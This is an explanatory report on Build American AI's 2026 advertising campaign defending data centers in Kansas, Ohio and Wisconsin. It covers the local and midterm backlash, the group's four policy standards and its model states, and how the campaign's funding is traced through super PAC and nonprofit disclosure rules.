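# Build American AI's 2026 advertising campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin

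## Data centers and the opposition to them by August 2026

On 31 August 2026, Build American AI, a US advocacy nonprofit, announced an advertising campaign defending data center construction, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Data centers are the server-filled buildings in which AI systems run. State leaders of both parties had competed to attract them a year earlier, but by the summer of 2026 candidates of both parties were running against them. The announcement came nine weeks before the midterm elections for the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governorships.

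Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. Super PACs are one kind of 527, a political group under section 527 of the US tax code. A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work, generally without publicly naming its donors. An issue ad argues about a policy without telling people how to vote.

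### What a data center is and how much power it needs

A data center houses computer servers and the storage, network and cooling equipment that keeps them working. Data centers long predate the AI boom. Those in the US used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). By August 2026, more than 4,000 were online across the country and over 3,000 more were proposed or in progress, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*.

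AI companies need so many data centers because they use computing power both to train their models and to run them. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Once the model is in service, every user request takes further computation, called inference, so demand rises with the number of users as well as the size of the models. This demand led to "hyperscale" centers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* describes as very large, warehouse-like facilities containing thousands of servers. The Trump administration also encouraged construction in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a rapid buildout.

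People in the industry usually measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts). A new data center can require 100 to 1,000 megawatts, which EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, equates with the demand of 80,000 to 800,000 average homes. The biggest campuses well exceed that range. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned AI data center that the research group Epoch AI (2026) tracks, should have about 2,263 megawatts of capacity for its computers in 2028, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

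That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically run at 60 to 80% of capacity. Even at 60%, Fairwater's computers would draw about 1,360 megawatts, or about 1.7 times San Diego's average, not counting cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50% to a site's capacity.

US AI data centers will together need 20 to 30 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts) by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which puts the upper figure at about 5% of average US power generation and calls that share large but manageable. The strain is local, because the new plants and lines have to be built in particular places and, as EPRI points out, a developer can often put up a data center much faster than a utility can build the plants and lines to serve it.

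### Who decides on a project

No single authority approves a data center. The first decision generally belongs to a city council, county board or zoning board, which controls how landowners may use a site and can attach conditions on matters such as noise or the distance from houses. It can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers. Some places have done so before any developer applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several, among them Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 after developers had approached its neighbors. (Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, that follows the political risks to data center projects.)

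State utility commissions set the rates and terms on which regulated utilities serve their customers. They therefore have a large say in how the cost of new power plants and lines is divided between data centers and ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay regulated bills. Commissions can use a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers that aims to make them pay the costs they cause. They can also screen projects before they proceed. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas directed his state's commission to audit every data center seeking a permit before it could move forward, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

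Legislatures write the rules that the commissions follow. They also grant or repeal the tax exemptions that states use to attract developers, and they can impose statewide moratoriums. Governors can do some of this themselves. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. The federal government has a narrower role in approvals, mostly involving permits for the energy infrastructure around a site. In some places voters decide directly. Data Center Watch found that 17 ballot measures on data centers had advanced during the 2026 election cycle, on subjects from zoning to noise limits.

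A developer therefore usually needs several bodies to agree, which gives opponents several chances to stop a project. But a local refusal does not always stop it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

### From local hearings to the midterms

Residents first fought data centers one project at a time, at local board hearings on each application. Their objections have changed little since. *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) lists fears of higher electricity bills, dry wells, air pollution, noise and a changed community, as well as resentment of state tax breaks. Opponents also say that a finished data center employs few people for its size. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, asked about the improvements that utilities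 make to serve a new site, "Who does that cost go to?" She answered that it goes to the utility's customers.

Other objections have little to do with the site. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told the New York Times that data centers were a "physical manifestation" of people's quarrels with AI and with the billionaires who build it. Amanda Litman, whose organization Run for Something works with Democratic candidates for state and local office, said in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) that people see in the buildings the threat they perceive from AI to their bills or jobs. If Greenberg and Litman are right, a developer that pays for all its own power would address only part of the opposition.

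Opposition was already growing quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch (2025) estimated that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed between April and June of that year, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined. The table extends this count using Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the two Fortune reports and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Opposition groups counted |
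|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | at least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

In August 2026 the latest available figures covered January to March, and the value for that quarter nearly equaled that of the whole previous year. The second-quarter total, published only in September, was lower. This suggests that the first quarter was a peak, at least for now, and that the number of groups had almost stopped growing by the summer, just as the issue reached national politics. Still, the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter.

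The totals also combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. Heatmap Pro, another tracking service, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition, and its numbers are much smaller: two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts. BloombergNEF analysts expect US data centers to demand 106 gigawatts by 2035, so the cancellations had not come close to stopping the buildout. But they were rising steeply, and Fortune reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

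State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Statewide moratoriums, proposed by members of both parties, came before legislatures in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of enacting a ban. Voters then began raising the subject with candidates unprompted. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic primary for a Michigan seat in the US House in August, told Keith that he had not been paying attention to data centers a year before. Developers had since proposed four in his district.

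By late August many politicians had reversed their positions on data centers. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, but nine months later he was holding up new projects and asking to end tax incentives. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had welcomed a $20 billion investment by Amazon, signed an order placing new restrictions on developers. Elliott (2026) recounts in *The GOP's Data Center Panic* that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had supported construction but later endorsed a one-year moratorium. Representative Byron Donalds of Florida mocked opponents of data centers and said no bans were coming. A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on a single advertisement promising to "protect" the state from data centers, and he won the Republican primary for governor.

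The candidates had seen the polls, which showed large majorities against building a data center nearby. It is much less certain that the issue decides elections. Bedayn and colleagues note that voters ranked it behind concerns such as the cost of living. Data Center Watch, which has a commercial incentive to stress political risk, found only limited evidence in September that a position on data centers consistently determines who wins.

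### The Republican memo and the president's answer

In mid-August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, sent AI companies a one-page memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk", first reported by Axios. The memo concerned the race between Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and his Democratic challenger, former senator Sherrod Brown, who had spent millions of dollars on advertisements calling Husted the face of data centers in the state. The committee's private polling had the two in a "dead heat", according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026), and its memo described data centers as Husted's biggest liability in the race. The committee warned that if he lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one".

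The committee wanted the companies to fix this themselves by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." It also outlined a position for Republican candidates, which was to allow a data center only where the community had approved it in a local vote and the developer paid for its own power and water. It suggested that voters might prefer such a candidate to a Democrat who wanted to stop construction altogether.

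The memo is good evidence of alarm in the party but weaker evidence that data centers were costing Husted the race, because its writers wanted something from its readers. The New York Times read it as a plea to a wealthy industry to finance an advertising campaign. In Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, an anonymous Republican operative accused the party's committees of trying to "shake down" technology companies while holding back money that could have helped candidates under attack. Hochul also objected, saying it was not the Senate's job to tell companies how to market their products. But some in the industry agreed with the memo's diagnosis. The venture capital investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the situation a "powder keg" and wrote that AI companies had failed at the basics of selling themselves.

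President Trump had tried to address complaints about electricity bills earlier in the year by persuading Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to sign a ratepayer protection pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades that their projects require. He called Abbott's change of course a mistake, though he added that he was not taking positions and that other communities would want the projects. At a White House event on 19 August, he said that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center for the jobs and taxes, and acknowledged that the industry could use "a little public relations help".

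On 31 August, the day Build American AI announced its campaign, the president dropped the qualifications. He wrote on his platform Truth Social that the only reason a community would not want data centers was that it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Those who preferred to be rich, with lower taxes and plentiful jobs, should "let Data Reign", he said. He added that China could not be happier with the movement against data centers and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame."

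ABC News' *Let Data Reign* (2026) reported the president's post alongside softer comments that Vice President JD Vance made to reporters the same day. Vance attributed "probably 99%" of the backlash to places where a data center meant higher bills, and said that companies should build power plants along with their data centers and put electricity back into the grid. That was close to the memo's advice on costs. The president's post was hard to reconcile with the other half of the memo's advice, on the local vote, because it left communities no respectable reason to vote no.

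Republican candidates had to choose between their voters and Trump, and some had tried to avoid choosing. Donalds's advertisement presented his promise to protect Florida as support for Trump by linking it to the ratepayer pledge. In August, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan campaigned with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned there against a broad moratorium. The next day, Barrett began airing an advertisement claiming he had stood up to his own party over tax money for data centers. In Wisconsin, Representative Tom Tiffany, whom Trump had endorsed for governor, was attacking his opponent as "Data Center David Crowley".

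Before the post, Aaron Ford, the Democratic candidate for governor of Nevada, had already used the president's remarks of 19 August to argue that the president and the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, were in "lockstep on data centers". The new post gave other Democrats the same opportunity, and Axios' *Let data reign* judged that it could close off the escape route that Republicans had spent weeks preparing. Axios contrasted the president's scolding of doubters with the industry's effort to persuade them.

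## What Build American AI announced on 31 August 2026

Build American AI gave its announcement to Axios first. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the group planned to spend millions of dollars, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions. It was also launching a political committee called Building the Future. The group's message was that the US should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment.

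### The states, the activities and the new committee

The choice of states suits both the election calendar and the industry's building plans. None of the three sitting governors was on the November ballot, so each state would have a new governor when its legislature met in 2027. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) found that the AI industry had a stake in all three states. Developers were planning many projects in Kansas, where candidates in both parties' primaries for governor had argued over a possible moratorium. Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in Ohio. OpenAI was planning a large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Its president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future.

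The group said it would spend the money on paid advertising, grassroots engagement (recruiting members of the public to support a cause), research, earned media (news coverage that an organization gets without paying for it) and public education. These categories overlap, since an ad about how data centers use water could also count as public education. Axios did not report how the money would be divided among them.

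Building the Future is a 527 organization, and Axios describes it as a super PAC. Its stated purpose is to back state and federal candidates who share Build American AI's agenda and oppose those who do not. Leading the Future's affiliates had so far spent their money on US House and Senate races, so the new committee would extend the network's election work to the state politicians who write and sign data center laws. It would also be free to do election work, which the nonprofit can do only to a limited extent.

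For now, however, the group said it was concentrating on issues, not specific races. Together with its plan to expand as the 2027 bills took shape, this suggests that state legislation was its main target. But influencing legislation is hard to separate from influencing races so close to an election. An issue ad that makes data centers more popular in Ohio helps any candidate whom opponents have attacked for supporting them, even if the ad names nobody. And a legislator who knew of the new committee had reason to think about its money before voting on a bill in 2027.

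### What the $50 million was

Build American AI said it had about $50 million in cash on hand but did not commit to spending all of it on promoting data centers. It described the campaign's budget only as "millions". Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, repeated that description from Bloomberg's report and added that the group had not disclosed an exact figure.

Journalists soon conflated the two amounts. On the day of the announcement, a second Axios article described the group as "ready to unload a $50 million war chest" in defense of data centers. Three days later, the summary above Moore's article credited the group with "$50 million for pro-data-center campaigns", although Moore reported that the group had $50 million in the bank and planned to spend millions. On 9 September, Ecarma (2026) began *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* by saying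 that the group was "spending tens of millions of dollars" to win voters over, but a few paragraphs later described the $50 million as cash reserves, citing NBC News.

These versions could differ greatly. A $5 million campaign would match the group's description and use a tenth of its cash. The group was also already spending money on ads that asked people to sign a letter to Congress for a national AI plan. Even a published campaign budget would have had to cover the other four activities as well as advertising.

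Build American AI's balance was large enough to pay for a much larger campaign than the one it had announced, without first raising more money. But the balance is almost no help in working out how much the group spent on ads in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin.

### The four standards

In the announcement, the group set out four standards for state policy: protect residential ratepayers, safeguard water and the environment, make developers pay their share, and let each community decide. The Republican senatorial committee's memo had offered candidates a similar position two weeks earlier, but the similarity does not show that the memo prompted the campaign. Build American AI presents itself as bipartisan, and according to Ecarma, a Republican operative and an operative from Democratic circles run it together.

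Few politicians in either party would object to the standards as worded, partly because the wording leaves the difficult questions open. A developer's share might be only the cost of the power line and substation that serve its site, or it might also include the new power plants and wider grid improvements its demand requires, which cost far more. "Community" could likewise mean a city council, a county board or the voters in a referendum, and they do not always agree.

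Others in the industry made more specific proposals. The investor Gavin Baker published a defense of data centers on X, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to spread. According to Axios's summary, Baker wanted states to require new projects to use recycled water and closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water. He also pointed to large-load tariffs and ratepayer agreements as ways to make data centers pay for new power generation as well as grid capacity. A legislator could turn either proposal into a bill, but Build American AI's standards would need much more work. The group offered Colorado, Georgia and Texas as examples of how to do it.

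### Texas

The group gave its most specific praise to Governor Greg Abbott's policy, telling Axios that he had struck the right balance by making companies pay for what they consume.

Texas had begun to do this before Abbott turned against new projects. Senate Bill 6, which he signed in June 2025, covers electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. It directs the state's Public Utility Commission to make these users contribute to the cost of their grid connections, and charges them at least $100,000 for an initial study. Applicants must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, because developers often apply in several places for a single data center. In a grid emergency, utilities can cut off large users that connected after 2025 before they cut off homes.

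On 3 August 2026 Governor Abbott went much further and ordered an audit of every data center seeking to join the state's grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, were to carry out the audit together and approve no more connections until they had finished. ERCOT then delayed "Batch Zero", the first round of a new process for studying large requests together instead of one at a time.

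Interconnection requests in Texas had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is more than four times what BloombergNEF expects all US data centers to demand in 2035. Most of these projects will therefore not be built as proposed, and a grid operator that planned for all of them would build far more than was needed. An audit that removed speculative projects could protect ratepayers and help serious developers, who would have fewer projects ahead of them in the queue.

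Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF had warned the Texas audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. But the pause on approvals was narrower than the first reports suggested. About 300 large data centers could face delays, while many other projects fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

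By 10 August a growing number of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to Governor Abbott's standards for data centers, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, found industry leaders promoting the audit while policy specialists doubted that it would do much to restrain growth. This industry support may explain why an industry-funded group could hold up Abbott as a model, even though he had just stopped approvals and President Trump had called his change of course a mistake. Developers can live with a temporary pause followed by clear rules on costs more easily than with an open-ended moratorium. But when the group recommended Abbott's policy, nobody yet knew what would follow the pause. ERCOT expected to complete the audit by December, according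 to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

It is also hard to copy. In most of Texas, power plants belong to companies that compete to sell electricity and build new plants at their own risk. In Kansas and Wisconsin, regulated utilities own most of the plants and recover the cost from their customers over decades. If a data center there closes early or uses less power than its owner promised, the other customers may have to pay for a plant built to serve it. A rule about connection costs, like the one in Senate Bill 6, would not remove that risk.

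### Georgia and Colorado

Georgia's electricity rules are the more useful example for Kansas and Wisconsin because its utilities work more like theirs. In January 2025, Georgia's Public Service Commission allowed Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, to put new customers using more than 100 megawatts on special terms meant to recover the full cost of serving them. Even so, in November 2025, voters replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats after a campaign largely about electricity bills.

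Axios mentioned a different Georgia policy, the state's sales tax exemption for equipment at qualifying data centers. In 2024 the legislature voted to suspend the exemption for new projects for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, vetoed the bill.

Two of the models conflict on tax breaks for data centers. Kemp protected one, while Abbott has asked to end those in Texas. The standard that developers should pay their share does not help a legislator choose between them. Georgia can meet that standard and still give up the sales tax if it covers only electricity, but the exemption is hard to defend if it covers public costs in general. Baker answers that the property tax from a data center can outweigh the lost sales tax. That may be true for the county that collects the property tax, but the state also loses sales tax revenue and gets no property tax in return.

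Colorado is the least informative of the group's three model states. Axios explained its inclusion only by noting that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had been "bullish" on data centers. A governor's enthusiasm may attract developers, but it gives other states no rule to adopt. It may also not last in Colorado, because term limits require Polis to leave office in January 2027, just as the legislative sessions targeted by the campaign begin. Including Colorado is politically useful, though, because the other two states have Republican governors.

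### Water and local choice

Axios reported nothing about water in the three states. Senate Bill 6 is an electricity law, and neither Georgia's tax exemption nor its rule for large customers limits data centers' water use. The models therefore offer little guidance on the second standard.

Communities have less choice in Texas. Cities there can zone land, but counties generally cannot, and developers often want the large, cheap sites outside city limits. Residents there can object to a data center, but their county government has little power to refuse one. Abbott's pause took the decision further from residents, since it also delayed projects that some communities wanted. Counties in Georgia and Colorado can zone land, so those states are better examples of local choice than Texas, whose governor the group praised.

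The group's own language also seems to conflict with letting communities decide. In a statement to Bloomberg, quoted by Wilkins, a representative said that the stakes were too high to let "the loudest and most extreme voices" determine the country's future, and that driving investment away would mean fewer jobs and weaker communities. Yet 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their own community, according to an Annenberg survey reported by Axios. If each community decided for itself, many would probably refuse, at least until local opinion changed.

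## Who pays for the campaign and what has to be disclosed

Build American AI does not name its donors. Most public information about the money connected to the campaign comes from reports that the super PACs in the same network file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Those reports cover about $76 million in donations, but they show the source of very little of the $50 million that Build American AI said it held.

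### The network and its leaders

Leading the Future collects the largest donations and passes much of the money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Using separate committees lets the same donors help allies in both parties without asking a Democrat to accept support from a committee that also pays for Republican ads. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online profile of the network, traces this arrangement to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

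Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Moffatt was digital director of a Mitt Romney campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake. Fairshake helped unseat Ohio Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and Brown is challenging Husted in 2026.

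Moffatt and Vlasto also spoke for Build American AI when it launched, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, is a former vice president of Targeted Victory who once advised the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Moore found that a construction trade group paid Leamer's consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024. That payment came before Build American AI existed, though builders do have an interest in data centers.

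| Group | Legal form | Role | People in charge | Reported outside donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects and distributes money | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto | $75.1 million |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic races | Josh Vlasto, treasurer | $500,000 |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican races | Britney Gonzalez, treasurer | $250,000 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Issue ads, recruiting supporters | Nathan Leamer, executive director | Not public |
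| Building the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favor data centers | Launched by Build American AI | None by 30 September 2026 |

Gonzalez is also treasurer of Leading the Future. The table leaves out money that the groups gave each other. Citation Needed puts the network's total at $80.8 million, but that figure appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future gave it to Think Big.

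### The donors on record

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists very few donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave $25 million on 22 August. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The form also lists $12.5 million each for Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but these entries divide the firm's gift between them and are not additional donations.

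Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, the only donation listed in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter. That brought total donations to the super PAC to $75.1 million. Ecarma found the same total in early September, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported no donations between July and September. About 99.9% of the money donated to Leading the Future came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.

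Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, gave Think Big $500,000 in October 2025. A year later, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the operation. At its launch, the network also named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a backer, and the news site NOTUS, citing the super PAC, listed him among the main donors. But Lonsdale appears in neither of Leading the Future's two reports, and the gifts listed there add up exactly to the reported totals. He may have given to another part of the network, such as the nonprofit, or only promised money.

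Promised money probably also explains why the network's early claims far exceeded its filings. It announced $100 million at its launch in August 2025, but by the end of that year the super PACs had reported raising $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in two equal payments. Andreessen Horowitz gave the same amount, also in two equal payments, which would have brought the total to $100 million. The Brockmans never made their second payment, which leaves $75 million.

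In April 2026 the network said that Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised a larger total of more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the claim alongside new filings, which brought the super PACs' reported donations to about $76 million. The gap was at least $64 million. If the network was still counting the Brockmans' missing $25 million, about $39 million remains unexplained. Build American AI is one of the affiliated groups, so donations made directly to it are the most likely explanation for much of that remainder.

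### Brockman's money and OpenAI's position

The FEC requires a super PAC to ask individual donors for their employer and occupation, so "OpenAI" appears beside Brockman's name in the filing. The entry records a donation from Brockman personally, and Leading the Future has reported none from OpenAI.

Brockman has said he donated in a personal capacity. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Brockman, its president, both distanced themselves from the super PAC, Leading the Future. In February, the super PAC had told the New York Times to expect the second $25 million by the end of March. OpenAI later published a blog post saying that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after that, in June 2026, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about how much the super PAC had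 distracted people at the company.

The public record doesn't justify calling the campaign OpenAI's, but the two are less separate than the blog post implies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to found Leading the Future, a super PAC related to Build American AI, according to Hashim and Irwin. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a large personal donation to the super PAC. Some employees regarded it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the campaign's result because it has data centers planned in Ohio and Wisconsin.

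### From donor to ad through a super PAC

When money passes through a super PAC, the public can see who paid in and where the money went next, but can't trace a particular dollar through the shared account. For example, Andreessen Horowitz made its second gift to the super PAC Leading the Future on 11 February 2026. On 24 February, Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission. All three payments became public on 15 April, when Leading the Future filed its quarterly report.

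The public learns about the ads before it learns who paid for them. When a super PAC spends $10,000 or more urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, it must report the spending within 48 hours. In the last weeks before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These reports give the amount and the candidate's name. Journalists learned from them that the network had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress.

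Reporting deadlines can still keep a donor's name from voters until after an election. The last regular report before the 2026 general election covered donations through 14 October. A super PAC could take a large donation the next day, spend it on ads immediately and not name the donor until a month after the vote.

The reports also give little information about what happens after a committee pays its suppliers. In 2025 Leading the Future paid about $386,000 of its $539,000 in operating costs to one firm, Prusik Partners, and described the work mostly as management consulting and legal fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), an analysis of FEC records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Delaware does not publish the names of a corporation's owners,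 so a report that lists such a company as the payee may not show who made the ads or what they cost to place.

A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, had already filed an FEC complaint in May that names Think Big, American Mission and their treasurers (*Complaint*, 2026).

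### From donor to ad through the nonprofit

If Andreessen Horowitz had given the same $25 million to Build American AI, neither side would have had to disclose it publicly. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported in 2026 that outsiders did not know whether any AI executives or companies had given directly to the group. One donation is on record, $500,000 from Leading the Future on 9 October 2025, and it is public only because that super PAC had to report its own payments.

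Television ads show their sponsor's name. The strictest federal rule for issue ads covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that mention a federal candidate, reach that candidate's voters, and run within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. A sponsor that spends more than $10,000 on such ads must report to the FEC within a day. If the sponsor is a nonprofit, it generally has to name only the donors who gave specifically for those ads, so donors who support its work in general stay anonymous.

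In 2026 the 60-day period began on 4 September, four days after Build American AI announced its campaign. The rule would have covered an October television ad in Ohio that praised Senator Jon Husted's position on data centers. The group could have avoided the rule by leaving out his name or by showing the ad only online. An ad that mentioned only candidates for governor would also have been exempt, because the rule covers only federal candidates.

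Broadcasters' records are more useful for finding out what the group spent on television and radio. Stations must keep a public file of political advertising online. For an ad on a national political issue, the file must show the sponsor, its officers or directors, when the ad ran and what it cost. For an ad on a purely state or local issue, the station generally has to list the officers or directors but can leave out the price. Adding up the prices in the files of every station in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin would give a partial total, which would depend on how each station had classified the ads.

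No federal law requires such a file for ads on websites or streaming services. Google and Meta publish libraries of political ads that show spending in ranges. Transformer used these libraries to estimate that Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March on ads that collected supporters' contact details.

The fullest account will come from the nonprofit's public annual tax return, Form 990. The return shows a group's total income and spending, its highest-paid contractors and any grants to other organizations, but it does not break down advertising by state. The public copy can show the size of individual large donations, but not the donors' names. Since 2020, groups of this kind have not had to give those names to the tax authorities.

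The return also arrives late. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, and an automatic extension can move the deadline to November, more than 14 months after the group announced the campaign. By then legislators will have dealt with many of the 2027 data center bills the group wants to influence. The 2025 return covers only the group's first few months.

State law adds few disclosure requirements in the three states. Kansas and Wisconsin generally require campaign finance reports only for messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate, so their rules don't cover an ad in favor of data centers, even when candidates are arguing about data centers. Ohio also regulates some broadcast, cable and satellite ads that identify a state candidate shortly before an election without telling people how to vote, but that rule doesn't apply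 to ads that name no candidate.

Lobbying laws may matter more in 2027. If the group asks people to press their legislators about a particular bill, it may have to register and report some of its costs. But lobbying reports usually name the organization that paid and not its donors.

### How much of the $50 million can be traced

The filing lists $500,000 from Leading the Future to Build American AI, which is 1% of the balance the nonprofit said it had in August 2026. A sentence in NOTUS's report could be read to mean that the amount was $5 million.

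The super PAC's later reports do not close the gap. Leading the Future gave the nonprofit nothing in the first quarter of 2026. Its largest payment outside the two federal super PACs was $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. It began the second quarter with $51.1 million, gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and ended with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those two payments account for the whole fall in its balance, so it cannot also have sent the nonprofit millions of dollars that quarter.

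A large transfer in July or August would not explain the $50 million either. The network's super PACs had raised about $75.9 million from outside donors. By early September they had spent more than $28 million on federal races, and $3 million had gone to Florida. That leaves less than $45 million. Hashim and Irwin found that the super PACs still had over $20 million in October, so at most about $25 million could have reached Build American AI. Interest and running costs are too small to change this much. If Bot Mutiny's figure of $34 million in cash for the network is more accurate, the maximum falls to about $11 million.

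At least half of the nonprofit's money must therefore have come from donors not named in the super PACs' reports, or from separate gifts by known donors. So far the public can trace only $500,000, and the other $49.5 million has no known source. These figures rely on the group's own statement of its balance, which no public filing has yet confirmed.

The nonprofit has probably raised more than $50 million, since it had also been spending money. When it launched, a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026. If it did so and still had $50 million in August, it had raised at least $60 million in under a year. The undisclosed part of the network would then be almost as large as the disclosed part.

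### Building the Future's first filings

Building the Future has registered with the FEC as a super PAC. It reported no donations up to 30 September, but by mid-October it had spent about $400,000 supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin concluded that it must have raised money after the reporting period closed.

The committee had spent $2.51 million by 1 December, all of it for Graham, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The tracker's latest figure for the committee's income was zero, from September. Four weeks after the election, the public still had no figures for who had funded the committee. The committee's post-election report, due on 3 December, has to cover donations up to 23 November.

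Even a complete report may not identify the original donors. If Leading the Future provided the money, readers can trace it through that group's filings to Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. But if Build American AI provided it, the report may show only the nonprofit's name.

South Carolina is not one of the campaign's three states. FEC figures cover only federal races, so any money Building the Future spent on candidates for governor or a state legislature would appear in state records.

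### The dispute over donor secrecy

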